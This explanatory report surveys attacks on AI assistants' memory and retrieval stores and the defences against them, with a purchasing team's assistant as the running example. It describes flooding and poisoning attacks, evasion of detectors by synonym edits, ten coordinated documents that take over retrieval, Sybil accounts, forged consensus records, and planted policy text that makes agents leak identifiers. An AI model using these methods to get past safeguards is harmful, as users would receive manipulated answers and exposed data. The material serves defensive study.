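GDI deliberately looked for data voids, so its high figures don't describe ordinary use. The figures also include answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% (roughly 20% of all its answers) and Mistral Large in 48% (roughly 34%). Even so, current models remain vulnerable when the only available sources are bad.

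GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches, which removes bad sources but doesn't supply the missing good ones. The sites then turned up in the results for one of 34 matched answers instead of 30. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to interpret.

Coverage also varies by language. Pplware describes a test in which Microsoft's Copilot rejected a false story about a Danish student's death when asked in English or French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene.

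### How a private memory differs from the web

Chatbots that search the web have several advantages over the purchasing team's assistant. Reporters and fact-checkers publish corrections, and some of these enter the models' training data. A website's address gives some indication of who runs it. In NPR's test, for example, ChatGPT flagged that figures about a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. A chatbot can also search again, or in another language, when the first results look doubtful.

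None of this helps much with a question about one supplier's deliveries. Nobody outside the team has fact-checked the supplier, and the 20 honest entries may be the only evidence. By web standards, nearly every topic in a private store is a data void. Filler may also look more trustworthy there than on an unfamiliar website, because it sits among the team's own notes.

The private store is also more vulnerable because it is small. The 3.6 million articles are a small part of the web, but 180 entries would outnumber the team's supplier records by nine to one. However, anyone can publish a website, while a flooder has to get text past whatever decides what the assistant saves. The team therefore can't use the Pravda audits to estimate how likely a flood is. The audits do suggest that if a flood gets in, the model's ability to recognise bad sources will help least on topics where the team has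 few records of its own.

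## Can a flood be told apart from honest bulk content?

Suppose the purchasing team's store gains 600 entries about its supplier in one afternoon. They may come from a product manual, or someone may have written them to bury the six complaints. Either way, they arrive together, concern one topic and contain almost nothing about late shipments. To be useful, a detector must block the hostile upload and let the manual through.

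A detector's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest material it flags by mistake. Because attacks are rare, the false-positive rate has to be very low. If a store receives 1,000 honest uploads for every hostile one, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about ten false alarms per attack, even if it catches every attack.

### Checking entries one at a time

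The most obvious check is to read each entry before saving it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on 120 questions from LongMemEval, with three plainly worded false memories for each question. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store, yet they cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. The memory system, Aegis, screens new entries for format problems, leaked secrets and hidden commands. Its screening caught 83% of hidden commands in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false memories. It refused 109 of 124,462 honest ones because they seemed to contain passwords.

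Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter wouldn't help much, because a false statement looks like a true one to any reader who doesn't already know the answer. Bland filler contains even less that a filter could flag.

Other attacks also exploit checks that look at one entry at a time. *MemPoison* split some of its attacks across several records, each plausible alone and harmful only when the assistant fetched them together. Checks made before saving stopped single bad records far more often than these split ones. A flood spreads its harm across many more entries.

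A memory entry's size is easier to check than its meaning. OWASP's open-source tool, Agent Memory Guard, inspects everything an agent reads from or writes to memory, and includes detectors for unusually large entries and rapid changes. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the tool caught 37 of 40 test attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. Fifteen samples are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. One of the three missed attacks was an oversized entry of 58,913 bytes, just under the 64-kilobyte limit. A second rule, which flags entries that have grown tenfold, would have caught it in normal use.

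Neither size rule would flag a flood, because flood entries are short and each one is new. The detector for rapid changes seems more relevant, but the reported results don't cover it. Version 0.2.2 of the tool also listed protection for vector stores, which search by embedding, as future work.

A team could instead set an alarm on the number of entries that arrive per hour. The supplier's manual would set it off at once, but an attacker could add two entries a day without triggering it and have 180 in place after 90 days.

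A large amount of worthless text isn't good evidence of an attack either. jamebobob (2026), in *mem0-vigil-recall*, describes a personal assistant that ran for 32 days on a modified version of Mem0. An audit of all 10,134 entries in its memory classed 97.8% as junk. The system itself produced most of the junk when it extracted facts from conversations. This is one developer's judgement of one store, but anyone who scanned that store for low-signal content would have found what looked like a flood, even though nobody had attacked it.

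### Comparing entries with each other and with recent questions

If an attacker writes many versions of the same remark, the versions' embeddings will lie close together. A burst check looks for this by measuring how similar new entries are to one another. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, set such a check to flag 1% of honest bulk uploads on a single topic. It caught every attack made of near-identical documents but failed once the attacker made the documents less alike. The check must also compare all new entries together, so it can miss a burst if the store is spread over several servers and each server examines only its own share.

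Another approach is to look for entries that match people's questions suspiciously well, which may expose planted entries because they have to lie close to a question to get a slot. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) compares each new entry with recent questions and rejects it if its similarity is more than two standard deviations above the average for honest entries. In a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, this caught 40% of the entries planted by MINJA and 20% of those planted by InjecMEM, with no false positives. These figures are based on only 10 and 15 planted entries, respectively, and recall for MINJA was 80–100% in other configurations.

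The method uses an entry's highest similarity to any recent question as its alarm score, so nudging the entry's embedding to lower the score also lowers its rank in retrieval. An attacker can get around this trade-off by editing words, which change in discrete steps. Gowda found that replacing about four or five words per entry with synonyms evaded the detector 80–100% of the time without any loss of retrieval. The substitutions lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, enough to get under the alarm threshold but too little to push the entry out of the retrieved results.

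Gowda's test produced no false positives, but the purchasing team may see some. Gowda's honest entries covered seven unrelated categories, including reminders, calendar events and configuration settings. In the team's store, a genuine record of a late shipment would closely match questions about late shipments, so a strict threshold might reject the entries the team needs.

### Hub filters at admission

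A hub, an entry among the nearest neighbours of unusually many questions, is easier to recognise. Instead of waiting for people to ask those questions, a system can keep a list of test questions and count how many of them would fetch a new entry. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, use this count as an admission-time defence. For a new document d and M test questions, the hub score is

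$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos(d,q_j) > \tau_j\right]$$

Here $q_j$ is the embedding of test question j, and $\tau_j$ is the similarity of the document currently in kth place for that question. The bracket is 1 if the new document would beat that similarity and 0 otherwise, so h(d) is the share of test questions for which the document would enter the top k. The filter holds back any document whose h(d) reaches a set threshold. With 5,571 test questions and a threshold of 0.0007, a document is held back if it would enter the top k for about four questions or more.

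In a collection of 100,000 financial and biomedical documents, the filter caught all 24 hubs built to appear for questions of every kind. In the main test, it also caught every hub aimed at one broad topic. It flagged about 1% of ordinary documents, including overviews and definitions. When the researchers turned the topic hubs into actual text, the filter caught an average of 91% of them over five runs, with a range of 79% to 100%.

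Setting a separate threshold for each topic caught no more hubs than a single global threshold, across five embedding models and two collections. The researchers had expected it to catch hubs that dominate one topic but don't stand out overall. It probably didn't help because embeddings all lean towards one side of the space, so a document close to many questions on one topic tends to be close to many other questions too. The exception was research on COVID-19, a narrow, isolated subject where a hub could escape both kinds of threshold. A purchasing team's store may contain several subjects like this.

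The filter also flagged 86% of honest hubs, the documents that naturally ranked in the top 1% for how often they were retrieved. For the purchasing team, these could include a good summary page about the supplier, which colleagues may use more than any other entry. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count can't separate natural hubs from planted ones and that someone would have to check where the documents came from.

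Flood entries may score low because each one appears for only a few questions about deliveries. The formula also becomes less effective at detecting copies as a flood grows. Once ten copies of a text hold the top ten places for a test question, an eleventh can't rank above the tenth, so that question adds nothing to the eleventh copy's hub score.

To guard against high-volume attacks, Pathak and Sharma propose adding a monitor that watches for many low-scoring documents gathering in the same region. They also propose an outside baseline that is updated slowly, so that mass uploads can't quickly change what counts as normal. Their tests excluded attacks that use several coordinated documents.

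### Ten ordinary documents around one question

Pathak and Sharma studied that missing case two months later, in August 2026, with the same 100,000 documents and k set to 10. The attacker adds ten documents that matter for one chosen question and hardly any others, rather than one document that is retrieved for many questions. The hub filter checks each document separately and finds nothing unusual. Pathak and Sharma assume the attacker knows the embedding model, the test questions and the threshold.

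On average, the ten documents took 9.96 of the ten slots, and 9.9 in a live index that used approximate search, as large systems do. In smaller attacks, each document took one slot. The researchers argue that an attacker needs no more documents as the collection grows, because they compete only with others close to the question. That holds only if the added documents are about other topics, since *PoisonedRAG*'s texts lost most of their slots when researchers added more correct texts on the targeted questions.

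The researchers then wrote the attack as ordinary, fluent text containing a false claim and gave the fetched documents to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model repeated the claim in 88% of its answers to the targeted questions. It never did so without the planted documents, as expected, because the claim was an invented code. A filter for unnatural wording flagged none of the texts.

For a flood, the loss of all ten slots matters more than the 88%, which depends partly on what the planted documents said.

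Checks on groups of documents gave partial protection. Besides the burst check, Pathak and Sharma measured whether new documents would appear for the same test questions. With both checks, the best attack still took 4.5 of the ten slots. Letting the checks wrongly flag up to 10% of honest uploads didn't reduce that number. The attack failed completely only when the checks were strict enough to flag every honest upload on a single topic. On a second collection, of general web text, the attacker took 7.8 slots.

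Keeping five or six honest entries instead of none is a real improvement, especially if the question needs only one of them. But the researchers wanted to know whether a more sophisticated check could close the gap.

### The limit on admission-time filters

Their answer begins with a proposition about any filter that uses only the embeddings of newly arrived documents and a set of test questions. Let A be the range of batches an attacker might upload, with their probabilities, and let B be the same for honest batches of equal size. Then

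$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(A,B)$$

TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any one event. It is 0 if the two kinds of batch look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a filter can only see how similar the entries in a batch are to each other:

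| Entries in the batch | Honest batches | Attack batches |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 20% | 30% |
| Fairly similar | 50% | 50% |
| Loosely related | 30% | 20% |

Flagging every very similar batch flags 30% of attacks and 20% of honest uploads. Flagging the fairly similar batches as well raises those rates to 80% and 70%. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, and no rule can exceed it because the total-variation distance here is 0.1. If the team tolerates false alarms on only 1% of honest uploads, the proposition limits recall to 11%. The best rule in this example would reach only 1.5%, by flagging one in 20 of the very similar batches at random.

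If honest uploads are mostly loosely related, an attacker can bring the distance between them and the flood closer to zero by writing loosely related entries too, as long as those entries still get slots.

The proposition is a standard fact about telling two distributions apart, so it holds for any kind of attack. How pessimistic to be about detecting floods depends on how close A and B are in practice. To measure this, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack and honest batches, using every feature they thought a filter could calculate from the embeddings and test questions.

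| Honest batches used for comparison | How well the classifier separated them from attacks (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary content, including niche topics | 1.00 |
| Niche uploads placed in the same regions as the attacks | 0.46 |

AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random attack batch as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers set the classifier to a 1% false-positive rate on a mix that included the matched niche uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks. It also flagged 3.8% of those niche uploads, so it could barely tell them apart from attacks.

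The gap between the two rows leaves more room for defence than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers created the difficult comparison by placing batches of real same-topic documents in sparsely covered regions of the embedding space. The niche topics already in their collection didn't resemble the attacks, and the classifier separated the two perfectly. The prospects for defence therefore depend heavily on how often honest uploads land in those sparse regions, which the experiment doesn't measure. Such uploads may be routine for a company that regularly takes on new suppliers and products. The operator of a memory store that rarely changes subject could treat them as unusual enough to review by hand.

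The classifier also can't prove that A and B are nearly identical, because a better one might find a difference it missed. It can only show that they differ by at least a certain amount. The proposition doesn't cover filters that read the text or use the sender's identity.

### Waiting for real questions

A filter that checks entries as they are added can't take into account the questions people will ask later. Pathak and Sharma therefore built a defence that runs at retrieval and measures demand, meaning how many different questions retrieve the same group of entries. It raises an alarm when recent entries dominate the results for one question but are retrieved for hardly any others. If the purchasing team uploads a new contract, colleagues will soon ask about its price, duration and penalties, so the contract will be retrieved for several questions, while documents planted around one question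 will not.

The researchers planted attacks on 300 questions and added 300 legitimate new uploads. The detector caught all the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and it raised no alarm for 714 ordinary questions that fetched the legitimate uploads. By comparison, the best admission-time classifier had caught 4.2% of attacks.

This is a strong result against an attacker who isn't trying to evade the detector. Pathak and Sharma describe several ways to evade it but tested none of them. An attacker could target popular questions, where there is real demand for the planted entries, and accept fewer slots. Spreading the entries over several popular questions would have a similar effect. An attacker could also add entries slowly, so that they no longer count as recent, or submit fake questions to create demand.

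A flood aimed at a whole topic could escape detection without any of these tricks. If colleagues ask about deliveries every day, the assistant will retrieve the filler in many different combinations, so it will seem to be often needed. The detector should work better against a small group of entries written for the new colleague's exact question.

Demand is also hard to measure in a small store. Someone may ask about an old quality complaint only once a year, so an honest note about it would have as little demand as a planted one. The 714 ordinary questions came from a collection of over 10,000, far more than one team is likely to ask about one supplier.

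### Reading the records instead of the text

Fetched entries can also look suspicious because of when they arrived and who wrote them. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, check three features of each fetched set:

- the share of entry pairs written close together in time
- how few different writers the entries have
- the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as one session

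Suppose the assistant fetches four entries. Three are pieces of the supplier's manual, saved seconds apart in one upload, and the fourth is an older note by a colleague. Three of the six pairs are close in time, which gives 0.5. Two writers for four entries give 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three of the four entries share an upload, which gives 0.75. In an example from the researchers' presentation, a poisoned set with these values scores 0.91, above the alarm threshold of 0.78.

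If the score is high enough, MemShield flags the set without reading the text. Otherwise, a language model judges each entry separately. The researchers tested 48 combinations of language model, retrieval model and data set, with four entries fetched per question:

| Method | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Language model judging each entry | 38% |
| Records only | 99% |
| Records first, then the language model (MemShield) | 99% |

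MemShield had an average false-positive rate of 9.6%. It made 67.8% fewer calls to the judging model than checking every entry would have required, but the second row suggests that the judge added little. Deshmukh and Das mention 12 attacks and a limit of about 8.2% on false positives in the workshop abstract, but the presentation lists two attacks, and 23 of the 48 combinations had a false-positive rate above 10%.

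Recall rose with the attacker's share of the fetched set, from 73% with two planted entries to 93% with three and 100% with four or more. This is encouraging for detecting floods, because a successful flood fills most of the fetched set.

Recall fell to 87% when the entries had spread-out timestamps, to 73% when the attacker changed writers, and to 47% when the attack evaded all three features. Someone with many accounts and a few months could evade all three, but an outsider with only one email address may not be able to.

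False alarms are the larger problem for the purchasing team. If a colleague uploads an honest manual and the assistant fetches three pieces of it, the three features have the same values as in the example. On the researchers' index of coordination, honest sets averaged 0.18 and poisoned ones 0.74, so few of the honest sets can have looked like a bulk upload. The false-alarm rate of 9.6% could therefore be much higher in a store made up mostly of long documents cut into pieces. Even at 9.6%, a team that asks 50 honest questions a day would get about five false alarms.

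### When a filter removes honest entries

False alarms matter more if the system withholds flagged entries, because it then hides some honest memories, as a flood would. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured false alarms by running four simple defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. A language model that screened each message before it entered memory blocked 9 of 2,250, or 0.4%. When the same model checked memories as the assistant fetched them, it dropped 2.2%.

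Because the assistant fetched ten memories per question, that second figure, though small, means that 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories, and only two had content that justified dropping them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question. In three of those 26 cases, dropping the memory turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Bhowmik detected no overall loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Presumably, most questions had other memories that helped, which would be less likely for questions about a fact recorded only once. The filter received each memory without the question or the conversation it came from, and it repeated its mistakes whenever the same memory came up. Giving it that context might help, but Bhowmik didn't test this.

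A detector could mark suspicious entries for review instead of dropping them. This would work for the team's manual, because the colleague who uploaded it can say where it came from. Review works less well when the detector raises five alarms a day and four or five of them are false.

### From ten documents to hundreds

Nobody seems to have tested these detectors on hundreds of bland entries. The best evidence that detection has limits involves ten documents written by someone who knew both the question and the filter. An attacker who knows only the topic may need many more entries, and those should be easier to detect as a group.

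The size of that advantage can be estimated with another invented example. Suppose flood entries differ from honest ones on some measurable trait, such as the number of specific facts per sentence, by only 0.2 standard deviations. One entry reveals almost nothing, but averaging over a batch of n independent entries increases the difference to 0.2√n standard deviations of that average. With a 1% false-positive rate and normally distributed averages, the detector would catch:

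| Entries in the batch | Difference in the average | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 standard deviations | 4.5% |
| 40 | 1.3 | 14% |
| 180 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 600 | 4.9 | 99.5% |

A difference that doesn't help detect a batch of ten entries could therefore expose a batch of 600. Pathak and Sharma's proposition allows for this, because it compares attack and honest batches of the same size, and the distance between them can grow as the batches get larger. The 4.2% recall for batches of ten is weak evidence about recall for a batch of 600.

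But the calculation makes detection look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, real manuals differ from one another in style, so their averages vary more than those of independent entries would, and a dull but honest manual could look like a flood. Second, an attacker can divide 600 entries into 60 batches of ten and send them over several months, so the detector has to recognise that the batches belong together. Grouping entries by topic would help. Knowing that they came from one source would also help, unless the attacker has many accounts.

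Unlike the ten planted documents, low-signal content can also be recognized by its lack of useful information. A language model can read 50 entries about deliveries and find that none contains a date, quantity or event, which their embeddings may not show. The audit of the Mem0 store suggests that this check would also flag plenty of honest material, but mistaking who wrote an entry may not matter much here. The system can give the slot of an entry with no useful information to another entry, whether a competitor planted it or a colleague uploaded it.

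That doesn't work for a slanted flood. The competitor's 40 unfavourable remarks make vague claims about the supplier, but some honest complaints are just as vague. Removing every entry without a date or an order number could delete a colleague's warning that the supplier had become unreliable.

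## Can retrieval be built so that volume buys no influence?

A memory system can limit the effect of a flood without detecting it. The purchasing team could change how the system selects entries to retrieve, or how the model combines them, so that an attacker's 200th entry adds no more influence than the second. The limit that Pathak and Sharma proved for admission filters doesn't apply to such rules, because they don't try to distinguish hostile uploads from honest ones, so they also restrict honest contributors.

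### Choosing entries that differ from one another

Ordinary top-k retrieval scores every entry separately, so ten copies of one well-placed remark can take ten slots. Maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, fills the slots one at a time and penalises entries that resemble those already chosen. Each round picks the entry with the highest score:

$$\text{MMR}(d) = \lambda \cos(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\cos(d,s)$$

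Here d is a candidate entry, q is the question and S is the set of entries chosen so far. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary ranking.

In an invented case with three slots and λ = 0.5, the store holds three copies of a bland remark and two records of late shipments, one for March and one for June. The remark matches the question most closely, at 0.80, so one copy takes the first slot. The remark has a similarity of 0.70 to the March record and 0.68 to the June record, and the two records have a similarity of 0.80 to each other.

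| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Score for the second slot | Score for the third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the remark | 0.80 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Late shipment in March | 0.78 | 0.39 − 0.35 = 0.04 | already chosen |
| Late shipment in June | 0.74 | 0.37 − 0.34 = 0.03 | 0.37 − 0.40 = −0.03 |

Both records get a slot, whereas the ordinary ranking would have fetched three copies of the remark.

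Suppose two different bland remarks replace the two spare copies. Each has a similarity of 0.79 to the question, and 0.62 to the first remark and to the other new one. Each scores 0.395 − 0.31 = 0.085, which beats the March record, so filler takes all three slots again. Diversity re-ranking removes copies but favors varied filler, which a language model can easily produce.

*ER-MIA* calls for work on diverse retrieval but didn't test it, and one of its results is a reason for caution. For each memory in Mem0, the researchers injected two kinds of entry, a claim that nothing was known and an instruction to ignore the topic. With all question types weighted equally, this cut F1 by about 86%, compared with 73% for the more harmful kind alone. Using both kinds also doubled the number of injected entries, so variety may explain only part of the difference.

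The penalty also applies to honest repetition. The June record's score drops below zero only because the March record was selected first. If a quality manager filed six complaints on the same form, the penalty would lower the scores of five of them, although six late shipments are worse than one. A newcomer who writes about something nobody else has mentioned does better under this rule.

### Counting copies as one entry

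Under a stricter rule, the system groups near-identical entries when it fetches them and gives each group a single slot with a count of its entries. Some memory systems merge entries when they save them, but this rule leaves the originals in the store. If the system groups too much together, detail is lost only from that answer.

Collapsing copies into one slot removes most of the advantage of copying. In the earlier normal-curve example, ten copies of one well-matched text could have the same effect as about 7,400 independent entries. With collapsing, someone writing without knowing the question again needs about 7,400 different texts. But someone who can guess the question may need only ten remarks, worded just differently enough to stay in separate groups.

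If similar entries are collapsed into one, a label such as "appears in 47 entries" could restore the influence that collapsing removed. Counting independent sources would be safer. Schuster and colleagues found that naming a second supporter swayed models far less than repeating the text. One text with a list of supporters should therefore sway a model less than the same text repeated, although nobody has tried this with dozens of supporters.

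Collapsing similar entries into one can also erase the details that make honest reports useful. Six complaints about six shipments may become one complaint with a count of six, without the dates that would show whether the problem is getting worse. A newcomer who reports a known problem adds one to the count, and the assistant may never show what they wrote. The system could keep entries separate when their dates or order numbers differ, but an attacker can invent those details.

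### A limit on each source

The team could also cap the number of slots that any one source can hold. Return to the competitor whose 40 vague remarks raised the average number of unfavourable entries in the top ten from 3 to 7.7. If the competitor can hold only two slots, honest entries fill the other eight, and 30% of those are unfavourable:

$$2 + 8 \times 0.3 = 4.4$$

| | Unfavourable entries in ten slots | Chance of fetching none of the six complaints |
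|---|---|---|
| No flood | 3 | 0.5% |
| 40 remarks, no limit | 7.7 | 32% |
| 40 remarks, two slots at most | 4.4 | 2.4% |

The last row would be the same for 4,000 remarks. The competitor still shifts the picture from 30% unfavourable to 44%, but a larger flood would not shift it further.

That holds only while the competitor is a single source. Suppose it opens four accounts that pose as independent, known as Sybil identities, and adds ten remarks from each. The limit allows them eight slots in total, but even without it they would win only about 6.7 on average. The limit therefore removes entries only when one account happens to win more than two slots, which leaves the average number of unfavourable entries at a little over seven.

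John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, under realistic conditions, a system can't rule out one attacker posing as many participants unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Testing each identity for computing power helps only in part. An attacker with ten times an ordinary participant's resources can pass as ten participants, and one who can take the tests one after another can pass as many more. So creating each identity has to use up some resource, and the system needs a way to check that it did.

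The purchasing team already has such an authority, since its employer issues staff accounts. Email addresses and websites cost almost nothing, so the team could treat all outside text as one source and give it two slots in total. That would bring the average back to 4.4, but the supplier's genuine delivery notices would compete with the competitor's remarks for those two slots.

Staff accounts don't stop every attacker. Deshmukh and colleagues also consider a compromised internal writer, who has already passed every identity check.

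A per-person limit can also bury honest entries when there is no attacker. Suppose the best-informed member of a team, a quality manager, wrote 12 of the team's 20 entries, including all six complaints, and the other eight come from colleagues who wrote no more than two each. With ten slots and a limit of two per person, the assistant fetches all eight of the colleagues' entries and two of the manager's. On average, the limit cuts the number of complaints fetched from three to one. The assistant misses all six about 23% of the time, compared with 0.5% without the limit.

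Some systems instead let writers earn influence. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory shared by several AI agents that keeps a trust score for each writer and blocks writes from any writer scoring below 0.3. In simulations with 200 operations per agent, honest agents finished with trust scores of about 0.95, and an agent that injected bad content throughout finished at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before turning hostile fell to 0.25.

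These scores depend on the system detecting contradictions, flagged content or bursts of writing, and bland filler may produce only bursts. In the published scheme, a burst lowers the score by 0.025 and consistent writing raises it by 0.01. Both amounts shrink as a writer builds up a history. A colleague who uploads an honest, useful manual in 600 pieces could therefore lose trust.

The starting score is a problem too. Bhardwaj gives it as 1.0 in the description of the scheme and 0.667 in the tests, both well above the threshold of 0.3. An attacker whose account loses trust could presumably just open another. A starting score below the threshold would prevent this, but it would also block the new colleague until somebody vouched for them.

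### Answering from each entry separately

Limits on slots control what reaches the model. Other defences restrict how much hostile text can affect the answer once it has been fetched.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG. It splits the fetched passages into small groups, in the simplest case one passage each, and has the model answer the question from each group alone. It discards any answer of "I don't know". In one version, it then extracts the keywords from each remaining answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again. Because each keyword counts only once per answer, a passage can't gain influence by repeating a keyword.

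A simple vote shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose ten passages each produce one vote and an attacker controls k′ of them. If the leading answer among the honest passages is more than k′ votes ahead of the next, the attacker can't overturn it, whatever the hostile passages contain. The honest passages cast only 10 − k′ votes, so a guarantee is possible only if

$$10 - k' > k'$$

which means the attacker must hold four slots or fewer.

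On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues proved that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct under any attack within the limit they set. RobustRAG also cut the success rates of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%. They concentrated on small attacks, typically one hostile passage in ten, and state that the task is meaningful only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. That was a reasonable assumption for web search, their main example, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. In a memory store, though, a successful flood takes over most of the top results.

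Bland filler should do little harm at this stage, since an uninformative remark ought to produce "I don't know" and be dropped. If one honest complaint is retrieved alongside nine such remarks, its answer may be the only one left. RobustRAG would then be more useful against bland filler than its guarantee suggests, although nobody has tested this. It can't help if the filler has already pushed the complaint out of the retrieved results.

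Slanted filler is much more dangerous. Suppose the assistant fetches seven of the competitor's remarks, one honest complaint, and two honest notes that praise the supplier's punctuality. "Unreliable" appears in eight answers and "punctual" in two. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers to count, "punctual" is dropped, and the final answer is more one-sided than the fetched entries.

The vote works much better when combined with a limit on sources. If outsiders hold at most two slots, an answer that leads by six votes to two among the eight honest entries will still win, but two hostile votes could turn a lead of five to three into a tie.

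The method that provides this guarantee can miss facts that only one person has recorded. If the new colleague is the first to notice that the supplier has changed its carrier, that keyword appears once and may not reach the threshold. People who write more notes have more influence, since six notes by one person count as six votes. Grouping passages by author would give that person one vote, but would also leave fewer votes overall.

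Newer systems combine answers in more refined ways but still assume that few of the retrieved texts are poisoned. *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts, draws several subsets of three, and combines the results. By default, its tests poison 20% of the eight, rounded down to one text, so a random subset avoids the poisoned text 62.5% of the time. If flooding accounted for four of the eight, only 7% of subsets would be clean, and if it accounted for six, none would.

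To account for the reliability of passages, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) has the model answer from each document, checks every pair of answers for contradiction, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. It breaks ties in favor of documents that ranked higher in the search. A high rank on the web can reflect a site's reputation, but rank in the team's store reflects only closeness to the question, which the flooder's entries are designed to have. Seven vague remarks that agree with each other would also form a larger set than three honest notes. A reliability score based on who wrote each entry would suit a private store better, provided the attacker couldn't fake it.

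### When the flood becomes the consensus

A-MemGuard applies a similar idea to an agent's memories. For each retrieved memory, the model works out how it would answer using that memory alone. The system compares these lines of reasoning and drops any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks later plans against it.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, report that it cut attack success by more than 95%. That describes some of their results better than others. On a health-records agent, the share of attacks that succeeded at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but more of them still succeeded from start to finish:

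| Model and retriever | Attack success, start to finish | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 36% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 13% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 6% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

In the second setting, fetching eight memories instead of two cut the attack success rate from 42% to 4%. Wei and colleagues explain that more memories make a stronger consensus, which follows from their assumption that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. But after a flood, fetching more memories would mostly add filler.

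In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when forged entries agree with each other. They planted false records of an agent's own past checks, then added more records that cited the earlier ones. On a health-records task, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, with or without the A-MemGuard defense. A-MemGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 52% to 46% on question answering and from 48% to 38% on shopping.

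This is the closest test of a consensus check against a flood-like attack, though it's an extreme one. The comparison runs began with an empty memory, so the forged records probably had few or no honest ones to compete with. The test shows that the check fails when forged records form the consensus, but not how large a majority the attacker needs.

The mechanism could even reject an honest entry. If nine bland remarks suggest that deliveries are routine and one record points to a late shipment, the record is the outlier. A-MemGuard might drop it and save the reasoning based on it as a mistake to avoid. A newcomer's first evidence of a problem would be treated the same way. Someone who writes often could shape the consensus through volume alone.

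A very small memory has too few records to form a consensus. When *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for its own benchmark, it had to skip the consensus check whenever only one record was available.

Gowda points out that the check also needs more computation as the assistant fetches more memories. A-MemGuard also performed poorly on documents that read like company policy. In a test by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), it blocked eight of ten legitimate documents and caught only seven of 14 planted ones.

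### Keeping outside text apart

All these votes would be safer if the system knew where each entry came from. Ahad and colleagues devote the rest of their work to this kind of provenance. They set up three AI agents that shared a memory store of 90 background documents, and each agent fetched three documents per question. They then added one document, written to look like company policy, that led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports where they didn't belong.

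The logs looked normal, and one standard method for tracing failures attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases tested. A company acting on this diagnosis would retrain the model and leave the document in the store. The researchers call this the Misattribution Gap.

The defence permanently labels an outsider's document "external" when it enters the store. When an agent later fetches the document, the system removes any wording that specifies which data fields to include. Under this information-flow rule, the agent can use outside text as information but not as instructions. The defence blocked 107 of 110 attacks (97.3%), covering 22 planted documents on each of five models. Excluding nine cases in which the document did no harm anyway, it blocked 98 of 101 (97%).

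An earlier system, FIDES, kept its labels only until the end of a session. When the document came back in a later session, FIDES had lost the label, and it blocked none of those 101 attacks.

The defence was less consistent in a separate set of 55 tests. It blocked all 24 attacks involving financial data. On health records, it blocked 13 of 15 attacks with two models but only 1 of 16 with two others, Mistral-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The labels had survived in every case. Ahad and colleagues think these two models inferred the identifiers from medical vocabulary that had built up in earlier reports. The filter also looks for set patterns, so an attacker could evade it by rewording the instructions.

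The 97% figure is weak evidence about flooding because each attack used a single document containing instructions. Bland filler contains no instructions to remove, and labelling a remark doesn't reduce the room it takes up. To stop a flood, the system has to use the label when it allocates slots.

Suppose the team reserves seven of its ten slots for its own notes and leaves three for outside documents. The 180 low-value entries from the supplier's manual can now fill only those three, and the 20 honest notes share the other seven. The chance of fetching none of the six complaints falls from 73% to about 4%. Adding more manuals wouldn't change that, because they can't take the slots reserved for notes.

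This works only if the label describes where the text came from rather than who uploaded it. Otherwise, the manual would enter the protected section as soon as a colleague added it. The memory system also has to write the label itself. Karamchandani and colleagues planted forged records labeled as verified and as coming from the agent, and these passed a simple check of the declared source.

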